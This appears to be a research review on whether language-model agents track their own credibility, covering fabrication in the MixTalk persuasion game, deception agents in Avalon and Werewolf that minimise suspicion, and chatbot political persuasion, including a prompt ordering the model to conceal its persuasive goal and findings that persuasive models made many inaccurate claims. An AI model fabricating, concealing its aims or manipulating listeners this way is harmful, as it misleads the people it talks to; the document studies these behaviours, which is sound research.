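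Senders gained surprisingly little from lying. GPT-4.1-mini made no false claims and still scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Flash, which fabricated often and left out about half of the attributes in the smaller games. In those games, GPT-5-mini fabricated about a fifth as much as Grok 4.1 Fast, and both scored 0.51. Kimi K2 fabricated heavily and was the best sender in the smaller games, but in the larger ones receivers caught it more often and Grok overtook it. Grok fabricated about as much as Kimi K2, but receivers caught it far less. Mahmud and colleagues suggest that Grok was better at choosing what to leave out. If so, it may have estimated which claims the receiver would doubt, or it may have had a good general sense of which claims are risky.

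In the larger games, no pairing of sender and receiver models was stable, because one side would always have scored higher with a different model. A sender that could recognise its receiver might therefore benefit from adapting to it. But MixTalk senders don't know which model they face, and they send only one message, before the receiver does anything. They have to judge how believable a claim is from the rules and from general knowledge of how receivers behave.

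### Changing what the receiver can check

To test how verification affects the sender's choices, Mahmud and colleagues had Grok send messages to GPT-5-mini under two other sets of rules. When claims were free and GPT-5-mini could check nothing, fabrication and exaggeration both rose sharply. When GPT-5-mini automatically saw the true value of every attribute Grok mentioned, fabrication almost disappeared, but Grok left out more of the unfavourable facts. GPT-5-mini's estimates were most accurate when it saw the true values and least accurate when it could check nothing.

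The kind of misstatement therefore shifted much as the car example predicts, but this result came from one pair of models. The version without checks also removed the cost of making claims, which may explain some of the extra false claims. Grok could have adjusted by predicting what GPT-5-mini would believe, or it could have followed a simpler rule, such as "don't lie where there is a penalty", since the prompt described the penalty.

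Mahmud and colleagues also tried to improve Grok as a receiver. For each game, they found which receiver had scored highest against the same message. They calculated how often these winners checked each kind of claim and how much they spent, then added the figures to Grok's prompt, with a spending limit 25% above the winners' average. Grok's average score rose by 0.8% in the smaller games and 6.5% in the larger ones. Most of the gain came from spending less on checks, with no loss of accuracy.

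This playbook is a learned tactic in written form. It contains statistics about checking but nothing about how honest a particular sender seems. However, the test reused the senders' original messages, so senders could not respond to a receiver that checked less. If they learned that Grok was checking less, they might fabricate more.

### Trusting a claim without trusting the speaker

A MixTalk sender's payoff depends on whether the receiver believes each claim, so in that sense the sender has to anticipate what will be believed. But credibility in the game depends mainly on the claim rather than on who makes it. A buyer can accept what a seller says about the service record, because a check would expose a lie, and ignore what the same seller says about comfort. The buyer needs to know only what the seller wants and which claims can be checked, and the rules of the game specify both.

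*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) analyses an even clearer case. An employer wants to hire an applicant only if she did well in both of her previous jobs, but has time to interview only one of her former employers. He asks her about both jobs, picks one at random and hires her if that employer confirms her account. An applicant who did well in both jobs is always hired. One who did well in only one job can claim to have done well in both and be hired half the time.

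Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can do better than the random check on the total probability of a wrong decision across three applicants: one who did well in both jobs, one who did well only in the first and one who did well only in the second. The three probabilities must add up to at least 1, and under the random check they are 0, 1/2 and 1/2. The applicant's best policy is to claim success in both jobs, whatever the employer thinks of her character, so estimating her own credibility would not help her.

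Outside such games, a claim found to be false usually damages the speaker's credibility too. If a buyer discovers that a seller lied about the service record, he will probably doubt what she says about the engine. MixTalk leaves out this effect by setting the persuasion score to zero after a detected lie. The sender has to avoid detection, but it never has to judge how much trust it has left or try to regain it.

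The tournament also didn't test whether senders used an estimate of what receivers believed. Its comparisons changed the rules, which affected both the receiver's beliefs and the sender's incentives. A more direct test would keep the rules fixed and tell the sender that the receiver is unusually trusting or suspicious. If the sender then changed how much it relied on claims the receiver couldn't check, it would be using information about its credibility. Comparing its scores with and without that information would show whether the information helped.

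### A go-between that serves both sides

Negotiators can also rely less on their own credibility by confiding in a neutral third party. Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested this in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* with 344 people who bargained in pairs over a web domain. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business.

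In half of the experiment, pairs kept the deal they had made. In the other half, after each pair had agreed on a deal, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately for three minutes. It then proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both people accepted it. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. People in these pairs rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the half without GPT-4.1.

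Honesty is safer after the price is settled. Before then, a buyer who needs the domain urgently should hide her deadline, because the seller could use it to demand more. Afterwards, she can reveal it, and the seller can admit that he wants a quick sale too. Yang and Nyarko point to an earlier procurement experiment in which suppliers recommended the buyer's preferred location 94% of the time after an auction, compared with 42% before it.

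The model's proposals left the price unchanged in 73 of 75 cases and added terms such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer. Few of the original agreements contained any such terms. The model therefore helped with the part of the negotiation where people had the least reason to deceive each other. It did not make the seller's claims about his lowest price more believable while the price was still being negotiated.

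The pairs without GPT-4.1 had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention of being interviewed. Participants also rated their deals without having to live with the new terms. Yang and Nyarko take the high acceptance rate as a sign that people saw the model as neutral, but they didn't ask participants how much they trusted it.

Both sides still have to trust such a model to keep their secrets. They also have to trust its competence, since a person who can veto a proposal may still accept a harmful term without understanding it. And they have to trust it to act in their interests. Legal scholars disagree about whether a company that runs such a service can be loyal to its users while also serving its shareholders. Yang and Nyarko think this is less of a problem when the model serves two people in one transaction and nobody makes money from their information.

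The parties can also lie to the model. GPT-4.1 could read the negotiation and the interviews, but not the private instructions that described what each person really wanted. A buyer could have told it that a slow payment schedule was essential when it was only convenient, and the model would have had no way to check.

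## Looking innocent or guilty in hidden-role games

In hidden-role games such as Avalon and Werewolf, the same remark could be honest advice from an ally or a trap set by an enemy. Players therefore have to judge the speaker more than the claim, unlike buyers in MixTalk.

Avalon splits the players into a good majority and an evil minority. The evil players know one another, but most good players know only their own role. In each round, a leader proposes a small team for a quest and everybody votes on it. The team members then secretly play cards for success or failure, and the quest fails if anyone plays a failure card. The good side wins after three successful quests, and the evil side wins after three failed ones. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil, but the evil side also wins if it identifies Merlin at the end.

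In Werewolf, the werewolves secretly kill one player each night. By day, the survivors debate and vote on whom to exile. The villagers win by getting rid of every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they make up at least half of the remaining players.

How the others see a player therefore decides much of the result. An evil player whom nobody trusts never joins a quest and can't sabotage one. A werewolf who looks guilty is soon voted out, and when a villager looks guilty, the players spend a vote on him that should have removed a werewolf. Merlin has the most delicate position, because he wants the others to trust his intentions but underestimate his knowledge.

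### Asking how a statement will sound

An early attempt to make a language model consider how it appears came from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Avalon's Game of Thoughts*. Their method, ReCon (short for Recursive Contemplation), has an Avalon player go through four steps before it speaks:

1. It guesses the other players' roles from the game so far. This is the first-order step.
2. It writes private thoughts and drafts a statement.
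3. It asks itself how the other roles, both good and evil, would perceive the draft. This is the second-order step.
4. It revises its thoughts and its statement.

In one game, a model playing Merlin without ReCon objected to a proposed team by announcing that it was Merlin and knew the team included an evil player. This made it an easy target. With ReCon, the model expressed doubts about suspicious players without revealing how it knew about them.

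Wang and colleagues compared ReCon with a prompt that only told the model to reason step by step, then removed ReCon's components one at a time. Removing either the first-order or the second-order step lowered the success rate for both sides. These two steps made a notable difference for the good side, but for the evil side the revision stage as a whole had more effect. If the necessity argument is right, evil players should benefit most from imagining their audience, because they have the most to hide. They may have gained more from reviewing what they were about to say.

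However, good players with ReCon faced evil players without it, while evil players with ReCon faced good players who also had it. The second-order step might have helped the evil side more against easier opponents.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare more than 2,300 statements on six qualities, including logic, persuasiveness and how well they concealed private information. Removing either perspective step from the full method made the statements worse on all six. But when an agent had only the drafting stage or only the revision stage, adding the perspective step made it worse at concealment. Perhaps thinking about other players' minds gave the agent more to reveal, and it needed the other stage to avoid revealing it.

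Other Avalon agents from the same year did well without a step like ReCon's third. *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 separate modules for remembering the game, analysing other players' roles and strategies, planning, and learning from past games. No module explicitly prompted the agent to consider how it looked to others. The agents won nine of ten games as the good side and all ten as the evil side against a baseline adapted from a Werewolf agent. They won six of ten on each side without the analysis module, and five as good and six as evil without strategy learning.

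The evil agents were given tactics in their prompts. The prompt for Morgana, one of the evil roles, told the model always to pretend to be a loyal servant and to volunteer for quests. The model could still have considered how it appeared while planning, but it beat a weak opponent without a separate instruction to do so.

### Tracking suspicion of oneself

An agent can respond to suspicion by following a simple rule. *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025) describes agents that switch between attacking other players and supporting them. The prompt tells a werewolf to choose support if others suspect it, because that makes it less noticeable. To follow this rule, the agent has to recognise that it is suspected, but it doesn't have to know who suspects it, how strongly or why.

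The agent in *MultiMind* (2025) keeps a much more detailed account. It predicts how strongly each of the other players suspects it of being a werewolf, then searches for a sequence of statements that will lower the total. Its search method, Monte Carlo tree search, tries out many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. In a five-player game, each step of the search can branch into 36 options, covering seven types of action directed at any of the players. The agent also chooses a facial expression and a tone of voice. Its reward for a sequence is

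−(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)

where each s is one of the four other players' predicted suspicion of the agent.

These predictions are credibility estimates. Minimising total suspicion is a crude goal, though, because votes are all or nothing. Suppose players vote against the agent when their suspicion is above 0.5. Lowering one player's suspicion from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the total by 0.3 but changes no votes, while lowering another's from 0.55 to 0.45 reduces it by only 0.1 but removes a vote against the agent.

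More recent systems have mostly tracked how much an agent suspects other players, rather than how much they suspect it. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), every Werewolf agent starts the day by rating how reliable each of the other players is, without estimating how they rate it. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to detect deception in a simplified version of Avalon. Their training examples include an investigator's reasoning about what a strongly suspected player wants the investigator to believe, and why. On 25 new games, the best version of the trained model matched Claude Opus 5.5 and beat three other leading models.

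Asking that question helps the investigator see through a lie, but not find out whether anyone trusts the investigator. The deceivers in these games also relied heavily on tactics. Saad and colleagues had language models write most of the dialogue using a list of 37 tactics, including half-truths and reverse accusations. After the first round, GPT-5.2 updated each evil player's tactic based partly on the player's risk of exposure.

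### A player who wants to look guilty

Success in ordinary Werewolf is weak evidence that a player models minds. Suspicious behaviour is always evidence that someone is a werewolf, so a villager can vote for whoever seems most suspicious without considering what anyone wants or believes. A villager who works out every player's motives will usually cast the same vote. Mittal (2026) calls this the cue-sufficiency problem in *Triadic Werewolf*.

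Mittal made the cue ambiguous by adding a Jester, a role from human versions of the game. The Jester wins only if the other players vote it out, in which case everybody else loses. It must look like a werewolf without seeming to try, because players who recognise it as the Jester won't vote for it. A player who looks very suspicious might therefore be a werewolf whom the villagers should exile or a Jester whom they should keep.

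The werewolves have an advantage here because they know one another. If a player who isn't their partner looks guilty, they can infer that the player is either the Jester or an unlucky villager, and should avoid voting for that player.

Each game had ten players: six villagers, two werewolves, a Jester and a doctor who could protect one player each night. Players bid for turns to speak, debated, voted and gave reasons. The accused then defended themselves before a final vote. After every statement, the other players rated how suspicious it seemed from 0 to 1. Software then updated the speaker's running score, weighting the new rating at 70% and the old score at 30%, so a single odd remark rated 0.9 could raise a player's score from 0.2 to 0.69.

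Mittal ran 60 games with three models, and one model played every role in a given game. In half of the games, the Jester could learn from experience. After each game, the model wrote short lessons about what had worked and what to avoid, and the next Jester read them. These are the number of games each side won out of ten:

| Model | Jester's lessons | Jester | Villagers | Werewolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
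| GPT-4.1 | Off | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | On | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Off | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | On | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Off | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | On | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Overall, the Jester won 55% of games, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%. In 13 of GPT-4.1's 20 games, the werewolves helped vote out the Jester on the first day and so lost immediately. Their prompt included a warning that a player who acted too suspiciously might be the Jester.

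As a control, Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager in 11 games played by GPT-4.1. The villagers won all 11, compared with 35% of matching games with a Jester. Mittal concludes that GPT-4.1 had been following the suspicion cue, and that the Jester exposed its failure to reason about other players' incentives.

The control shows that the Jester made the difference, but the drop in villager wins overstates how badly the villagers reasoned. Suppose they always find the three guilty-looking players, but can't tell the Jester from the two werewolves and exile them in random order. Leaving night kills aside, the villagers win only if they exile both werewolves before the Jester, which happens a third of the time. The Jester wins the other two thirds. In the matching games, the villagers won 35% and the Jester 58%, which is about what one would expect if the villagers could spot guilty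 behaviour but not tell who was faking it.

Better reasoning might not have helped them. If a Jester imitates a werewolf perfectly, even a player who understands everyone's motives very well can't tell the two apart by listening to them. Mittal had DeepSeek-V3.1 read the public transcripts and guess the hidden roles, and it identified the Jester 25% of the time, no better than guessing at random among the four roles. A stronger reader might have found clues that DeepSeek-V3.1 missed. The werewolves' votes are better evidence of poor reasoning, because werewolves could use what they knew about their partner.

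### What the Jester learned

DeepSeek-V3.1 improved the most when it could read its lessons, going from three Jester wins to seven. To find out why, Mittal sorted all 141 lessons from the three models into three groups. First-order lessons recommend an action. Second-order lessons mention how others perceive the Jester, such as GPT-4.1's advice to accuse several players in quick succession "to appear erratic and untrustworthy". Third-order lessons contrast two impressions, such as looking like a werewolf and looking like a villager. By the usual count of nested beliefs, the lessons in this third group are still second-order, because they concern only what other players believe about the Jester.

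Eight of DeepSeek-V3.1's 52 lessons were third-order, compared with two of GPT-4.1's 42 and none of Llama's 47. About 64% of Llama's lessons were first-order, so roughly a third mentioned others' perceptions in some way. One of DeepSeek-V3.1's lessons is that the Jester, to avoid seeming "villager-aligned", should wait until the main suspect has gone and then vote for someone else, which looks wolf-like.

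Mittal takes this as evidence that DeepSeek-V3.1 gained the most because its lessons captured how different players would see the Jester. If so, the lessons gave the model something like a credibility estimate, except that the Jester wants others to distrust it in a particular way.

Alternatively, a Jester may need only a tactic that attracts suspicion. GPT-4.1 won seven of ten games before it had any lessons to read, and its later lessons favour erratic and aggressive behaviour over careful imitation of a werewolf. Across both conditions, its Jester won all 13 games in which it spoke on the first day and lost the seven in which it never spoke. In at least six of those losses, the werewolves killed it at night. The fall from seven wins to six with lessons is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the lessons.

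GPT-4.1's Jester may have succeeded because the other players were also GPT-4.1, which voted for whoever it found most suspicious more consistently than the other two models did. Having a Jester in the game makes suspicious behavior an ambiguous cue for voters. But if they ignore the ambiguity, the Jester only has to look as suspicious as possible, and never has to worry about looking too much like a Jester. The cue-sufficiency problem then returns for the player whose theory of mind the game was supposed to reveal.

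The rise from three wins to seven is also weaker evidence for the first reading than it appears. With only ten games in each condition, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time if the lessons had no effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 won four of its first five games in the learning condition, when it had few lessons to read, and three of its last five, when it had many more.

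A larger run with GPT-4.1 undermines the link between third-order lessons and improvement. In the main games, the Jester had the same name throughout each condition, so Mittal repeated the experiment, shuffling the roles and running about 30 games per condition. The lessons raised GPT-4.1's Jester wins from 62.5% to 93%, a statistically significant gain. Unless its lessons in this run were very different from those in the main games, GPT-4.1 benefited greatly from advice that rarely contrasted two impressions.

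The sorting of the lessons is also unreliable. A program sorted them by looking for certain words and phrases. It counted any lesson containing "villager-aligned" as third-order, and DeepSeek-V3.1 used that expression unusually often. Two language models sorted the lessons again and also found the most third-order lessons in DeepSeek-V3.1's list and the fewest in Llama's, but they agreed with the program about individual lessons no more than chance would predict.

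The prompt complicates both readings. Even without lessons, every Jester's prompt included the instruction "You must seem like a Werewolf, not a Jester." DeepSeek-V3.1 therefore did not have to discover that contrast, and GPT-4.1 may have used it without writing it down. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may play quite differently.

The results slightly favour the tactic reading. A Jester that merely looks as guilty as the two werewolves would win about two thirds of games against villagers who can't tell them apart, and neither GPT-4.1 nor DeepSeek-V3.1 did much better than that in the main games. But no condition removed the model's thinking about how it appeared while leaving its behaviour otherwise the same, so the first reading remains possible.

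An ablation of the lessons could separate the two. The experimenters would write a second version of DeepSeek-V3.1's lessons that recommends the same actions but leaves out every mention of what others will think. The lesson about voting would become an instruction to wait until the main suspect has gone and then vote for someone other than the favourite. They would also remove the line about seeming like a werewolf from the prompt for both versions. The other nine players would have to be the same in every condition and good enough to notice a Jester who overacts.

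If the stripped lessons worked as well as the originals, the actions alone would explain the benefit. If the originals worked better, especially against players who reacted in unfamiliar ways, the Jester was probably using the information about how it appeared. This comparison would require many more games than Mittal ran, because reliably detecting a rise in win rate from 50% to 65% takes about 170 games per condition.

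A model might still work out what the stripped lessons leave out. Mittal's suggestion to ask players directly about second-order beliefs during the game would help detect this. Experimenters could ask the Jester how likely each of the other players thinks the Jester is to be a werewolf or the Jester, then ask those players for their own estimates. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) already separates belief from action in a similar way, by asking a model in one prompt how likely a player is to be a werewolf and in another whether to vote against that player.

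The experimenters could then falsely tell the Jester that everyone has recognised it. A Jester that relies on an estimate of how it appears should start acting more like an ordinary villager, while one that follows a fixed tactic should carry on as before.

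## Political persuasion by chatbots

It seems an agent could succeed at political persuasion without knowing how credible it appears, because it can give reasons that listeners can judge for themselves. For example, trust may matter less for a campaigner who argues for more buses than for a Werewolf player who says "I'm a villager" and can give little evidence beyond her word.

In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), the philosopher Richard Moran argues that believing a speaker is different from believing a statement. A speaker who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, which gives you a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does. Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) describes the same difference from the speaker's side. A speaker can influence the evidence available to her listener, or she can invite him to trust her.

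Suppose the campaigner argues that frequent buses attract passengers because nobody likes waiting. Her listener can judge that from his own experience. If she says that passenger numbers rose by 40% when the next town doubled its service, he has to take her word for it or look it up, so only this second claim depends on her credibility. He might also think she is honest but misinformed. In Hinchman's example, a man who is told that it is noon may doubt the speaker's watch without doubting the speaker.

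Political arguments usually mix the two. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, he treats stating the premises of an argument as an exception to his account of telling. That works for the premise about waiting, but the listener has to take the 40% figure on trust, even if he can see for himself what would follow from it. The reviewer also doubts that telling always involves taking responsibility, since small children tell us where their toys are without doing so. A chatbot may be like the children, but a listener who can't check its figures still has to decide how much to believe them.

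### What made chatbots persuasive

The largest study of AI persuasion is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) published in *Science*. Their three experiments covered 19 language models, 707 political issues and 76,977 adults in the UK.

Participants rated their agreement with statements of a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked to a model, and then rated the statements again. The model argued for an assigned position, using one of eight randomly chosen strategies. Conversations could last from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion by comparing participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For example, if participants who talked to the model averaged 58 and the control group averaged 50, the effect would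 be 8 points.

They then compared different ways of making a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change to the chatbot | Extra effect on opinions (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Reward model added to open models | 2.3 |
| Reward model added to proprietary models | 0.6 |
| Imitation of earlier persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
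| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference in their persuasiveness probably comes from post-training, the training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The March 2025 version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are thought to be much larger.

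The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

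This reward model is the closest the experiments come to a model of the listener, but it predicts a response, as the order-zero traders' acceptance rates did. A low prediction could mean that the listener distrusts the chatbot, finds the point irrelevant or already agrees with it. Because the reward model reads the conversation so far, it may have learned to favor a different reply after a remark like "where did you get that?" Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this.

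Personalising messages to the listener made them only slightly more persuasive. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. Others were trained using these details and others such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

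Concentrating on facts and evidence was the best of the eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Two strategies that depend more on understanding the listener did worse than that basic prompt: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and responds without judgement.

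Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of this to information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Differences in density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and for 75% among models that AI companies had post-trained.

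However, the experimenters varied the prompts and the training and did not directly control the number of claims. A prompt that produces more facts may also change a model's tone or make it look better informed. Information density could therefore increase persuasion partly by making the chatbot seem more competent.

### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the claims, using a language model with web search to rate each one's accuracy from 0 to 100. The model's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of claims. Of the claims checked, 81% scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate.

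The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right with the facts-and-evidence prompt and 78% with other prompts. The reward model lowered the accuracy of open models by about 2 percentage points. Training them to imitate persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by about 5 points but did not make them significantly more persuasive.

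Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of features would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. In these conditions, models made 22.5 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, which is nearly seven inaccurate claims. On average, models made 5.6 claims and 16% were inaccurate, which is about one.

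The inaccurate claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. With the total number of claims held constant, conversations with more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, who worked on the study, said, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." Telling one model to make up facts also did not significantly change how persuasive it was. But that instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether lying helps.

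Listeners do not seem to have punished inaccuracy either. They could have looked up the chatbots' claims, but the experiment did not reward them for checking. In MixTalk, a sender lost its whole persuasion score if a check exposed a false claim. The chatbots had less reason than those senders to consider which claims a listener would doubt.

### Conversations and static messages

Talking to a chatbot persuaded people more than reading a message it had written. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. The figures for GPT-4.5 were 6.9 and 3.6. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants a month after the GPT-4o conversations and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

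Conversation may persuade better than a leaflet because the chatbot can address distrust. Someone who doubts a figure in a leaflet may stop reading, but in a conversation he can say so and get an explanation or further evidence. If this explains the advantage, the chatbot is responding to doubts about its credibility, possibly through a learned tactic such as answering every objection with more evidence.

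The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because a nine-minute conversation can also include many more facts than a 200-word message. Experimenters could separate the two by showing some participants the transcript of another person's conversation, which would give them the same claims but no chance to raise their own doubts. If live conversation was still more persuasive, particularly for people who initially distrusted AI, that would suggest that answering distrust matters.

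### Experiments during election campaigns

In a companion study in *Nature*, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change how people intended to vote. They ran experiments before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai note in their commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that the model was instructed to stay respectful and factual while tailoring its arguments to the participant's political preferences.

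Lin and colleagues compared the people who talked to each candidate's chatbot. Talking to the candidate's own chatbot instead of the opponent's raised the share who said they would vote for that candidate by these amounts:

| Election | Candidate | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
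| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These are voting intentions immediately after a conversation, not votes. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the shift in opinion remained when the researchers contacted participants again weeks later.

In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee objected that an earlier draft's evidence about which tactics worked was only correlational. Lin and colleagues' Canadian experiment addresses this by comparing normal chatbots with ones told to avoid facts and evidence. The share of participants intending to vote for Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after a conversation with the normal pro-Poilievre chatbot, but by only 2.5 after one with the fact-free version. For Carney, the instruction made no significant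 difference to vote intentions, and neither did a similar one in Poland. PsyPost reports that removing facts cut the effect by more than half on a broader measure of how much participants preferred a candidate.

### When more facts help regardless of trust

Facts thus contributed the most to persuasion in both studies, and most listeners had to take most of those facts on trust. Their trust therefore mattered to the outcome, but that doesn't mean the chatbot needs to estimate it.

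Suppose a listener believes each claim with probability t, and each claim he believes moves his opinion by d points. A conversation with n claims then moves it on average by

n × t × d

Hackenburg and colleagues observed a shift of 0.3 points per claim, which would fit a t of 0.6 and a d of 0.5, among many other combinations. With those values, 20 claims move the listener by 6 points. If the listener is half as trusting, they move him by 3. In both cases the chatbot does best by making as many claims as it can, so knowing t would not change what it does.

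Knowing t becomes useful if making too many claims makes the chatbot look suspicious. Suppose a trusting listener believes each of n claims with probability 0.8 − 0.02n. The best number of claims is then 20. For a wary listener who starts at 0.4 instead of 0.8, the best number is 10, and making 20 claims would achieve nothing. A chatbot that could tell the two listeners apart would persuade more people than one that always made 20 claims.

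GPT-4o was most persuasive when it made more than 25 claims, so the number of claims can't have put off most of its listeners, though it may have put off some. The weak effect of personalisation doesn't rule out a benefit from adapting to listeners' trust in AI, because the models received information about their politics and backgrounds, not about that trust. A chatbot with information about trust might have given some listeners fewer claims and better sources.

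The people who wrote the prompts also did some of the thinking about credibility in advance. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) reused the most effective prompt from the *Science* study. They explain that it tells the model to use facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it is trying to persuade. The second instruction makes sense only if its writer expects listeners to resist a chatbot that openly tries to persuade them. The chatbot can follow it without considering what any particular listener suspects.

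### Labelling the source

None of this shows how much more persuasive a chatbot would be if people trusted it more. To find out, experimenters have to change what people believe about the source while keeping the message the same.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested with 1,601 Americans whether labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. Everyone read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group was told that an expert AI model had written it, another was told that a human policy expert had, and a third saw no label. Of those who saw the AI label, 95% believed it, as did 89% of those who saw the human label.

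The messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on average. The AI label lowered the effect by 1 point compared with the human label, a difference that was not statistically significant, and made practically no difference compared with no label. The experiment could still have missed a small effect. More importantly, both labels described an expert, so the experiment can't show what would happen if readers thought the source was incompetent or dishonest.

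People's opinions of a source can also change without affecting how much it persuades them. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated a source as less competent when they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. In another, people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI. But rating an argument as persuasive is different from being persuaded by it. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 experiments, in which AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, but AI had less effect on people's intentions.

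The topic may matter too. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that it made no meaningful difference whether they thought it was an AI or a human. But when Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for COVID-19 conspiracy theories in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who thought they were debating an AI and about 13 points among those who thought they were debating a human. The chatbot had the same prompt in both groups.

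Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI label to be more persuasive, because people might see a machine as neutral. Instead, participants rated the supposed human as more neutral, and those ratings statistically accounted for much of the difference in persuasion. But participants gave the ratings after the debate, so they may have called their opponent neutral because they had come to agree with it. It made no difference whether the supposed human was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker.

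The comparison between the human and AI labels may also be biased, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. This may have removed the most suspicious participants from the human-label group but not from the AI-label group, making the human label look more effective than it was. The excluded participants were similar to the rest in initial beliefs, age and education, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out, since none of those measures suspicion.

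### Revealing intentions and bias

Telling people a chatbot's intentions has a clearer effect. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults each discuss one of 60 policies with GPT-5.6 Terra. They chose policies on which people had been relatively easy to persuade in the earlier *Science* study. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position to argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

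Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 with the AI label, but by only 6.3 when people had read the instructions. The AI label may have had no effect because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of every group said afterwards that they had been.

The instructions revealed to the third group the chatbot's intentions, its method and its orders to hide what it was doing, so they also gave people a reason to doubt its honesty. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say how much each part contributed. Openness about intentions doesn't necessarily prevent persuasion, since participants in the *Nature* experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

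Accusations of political bias also reduce a chatbot's influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that the model's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version also described the political donations of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and showed a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

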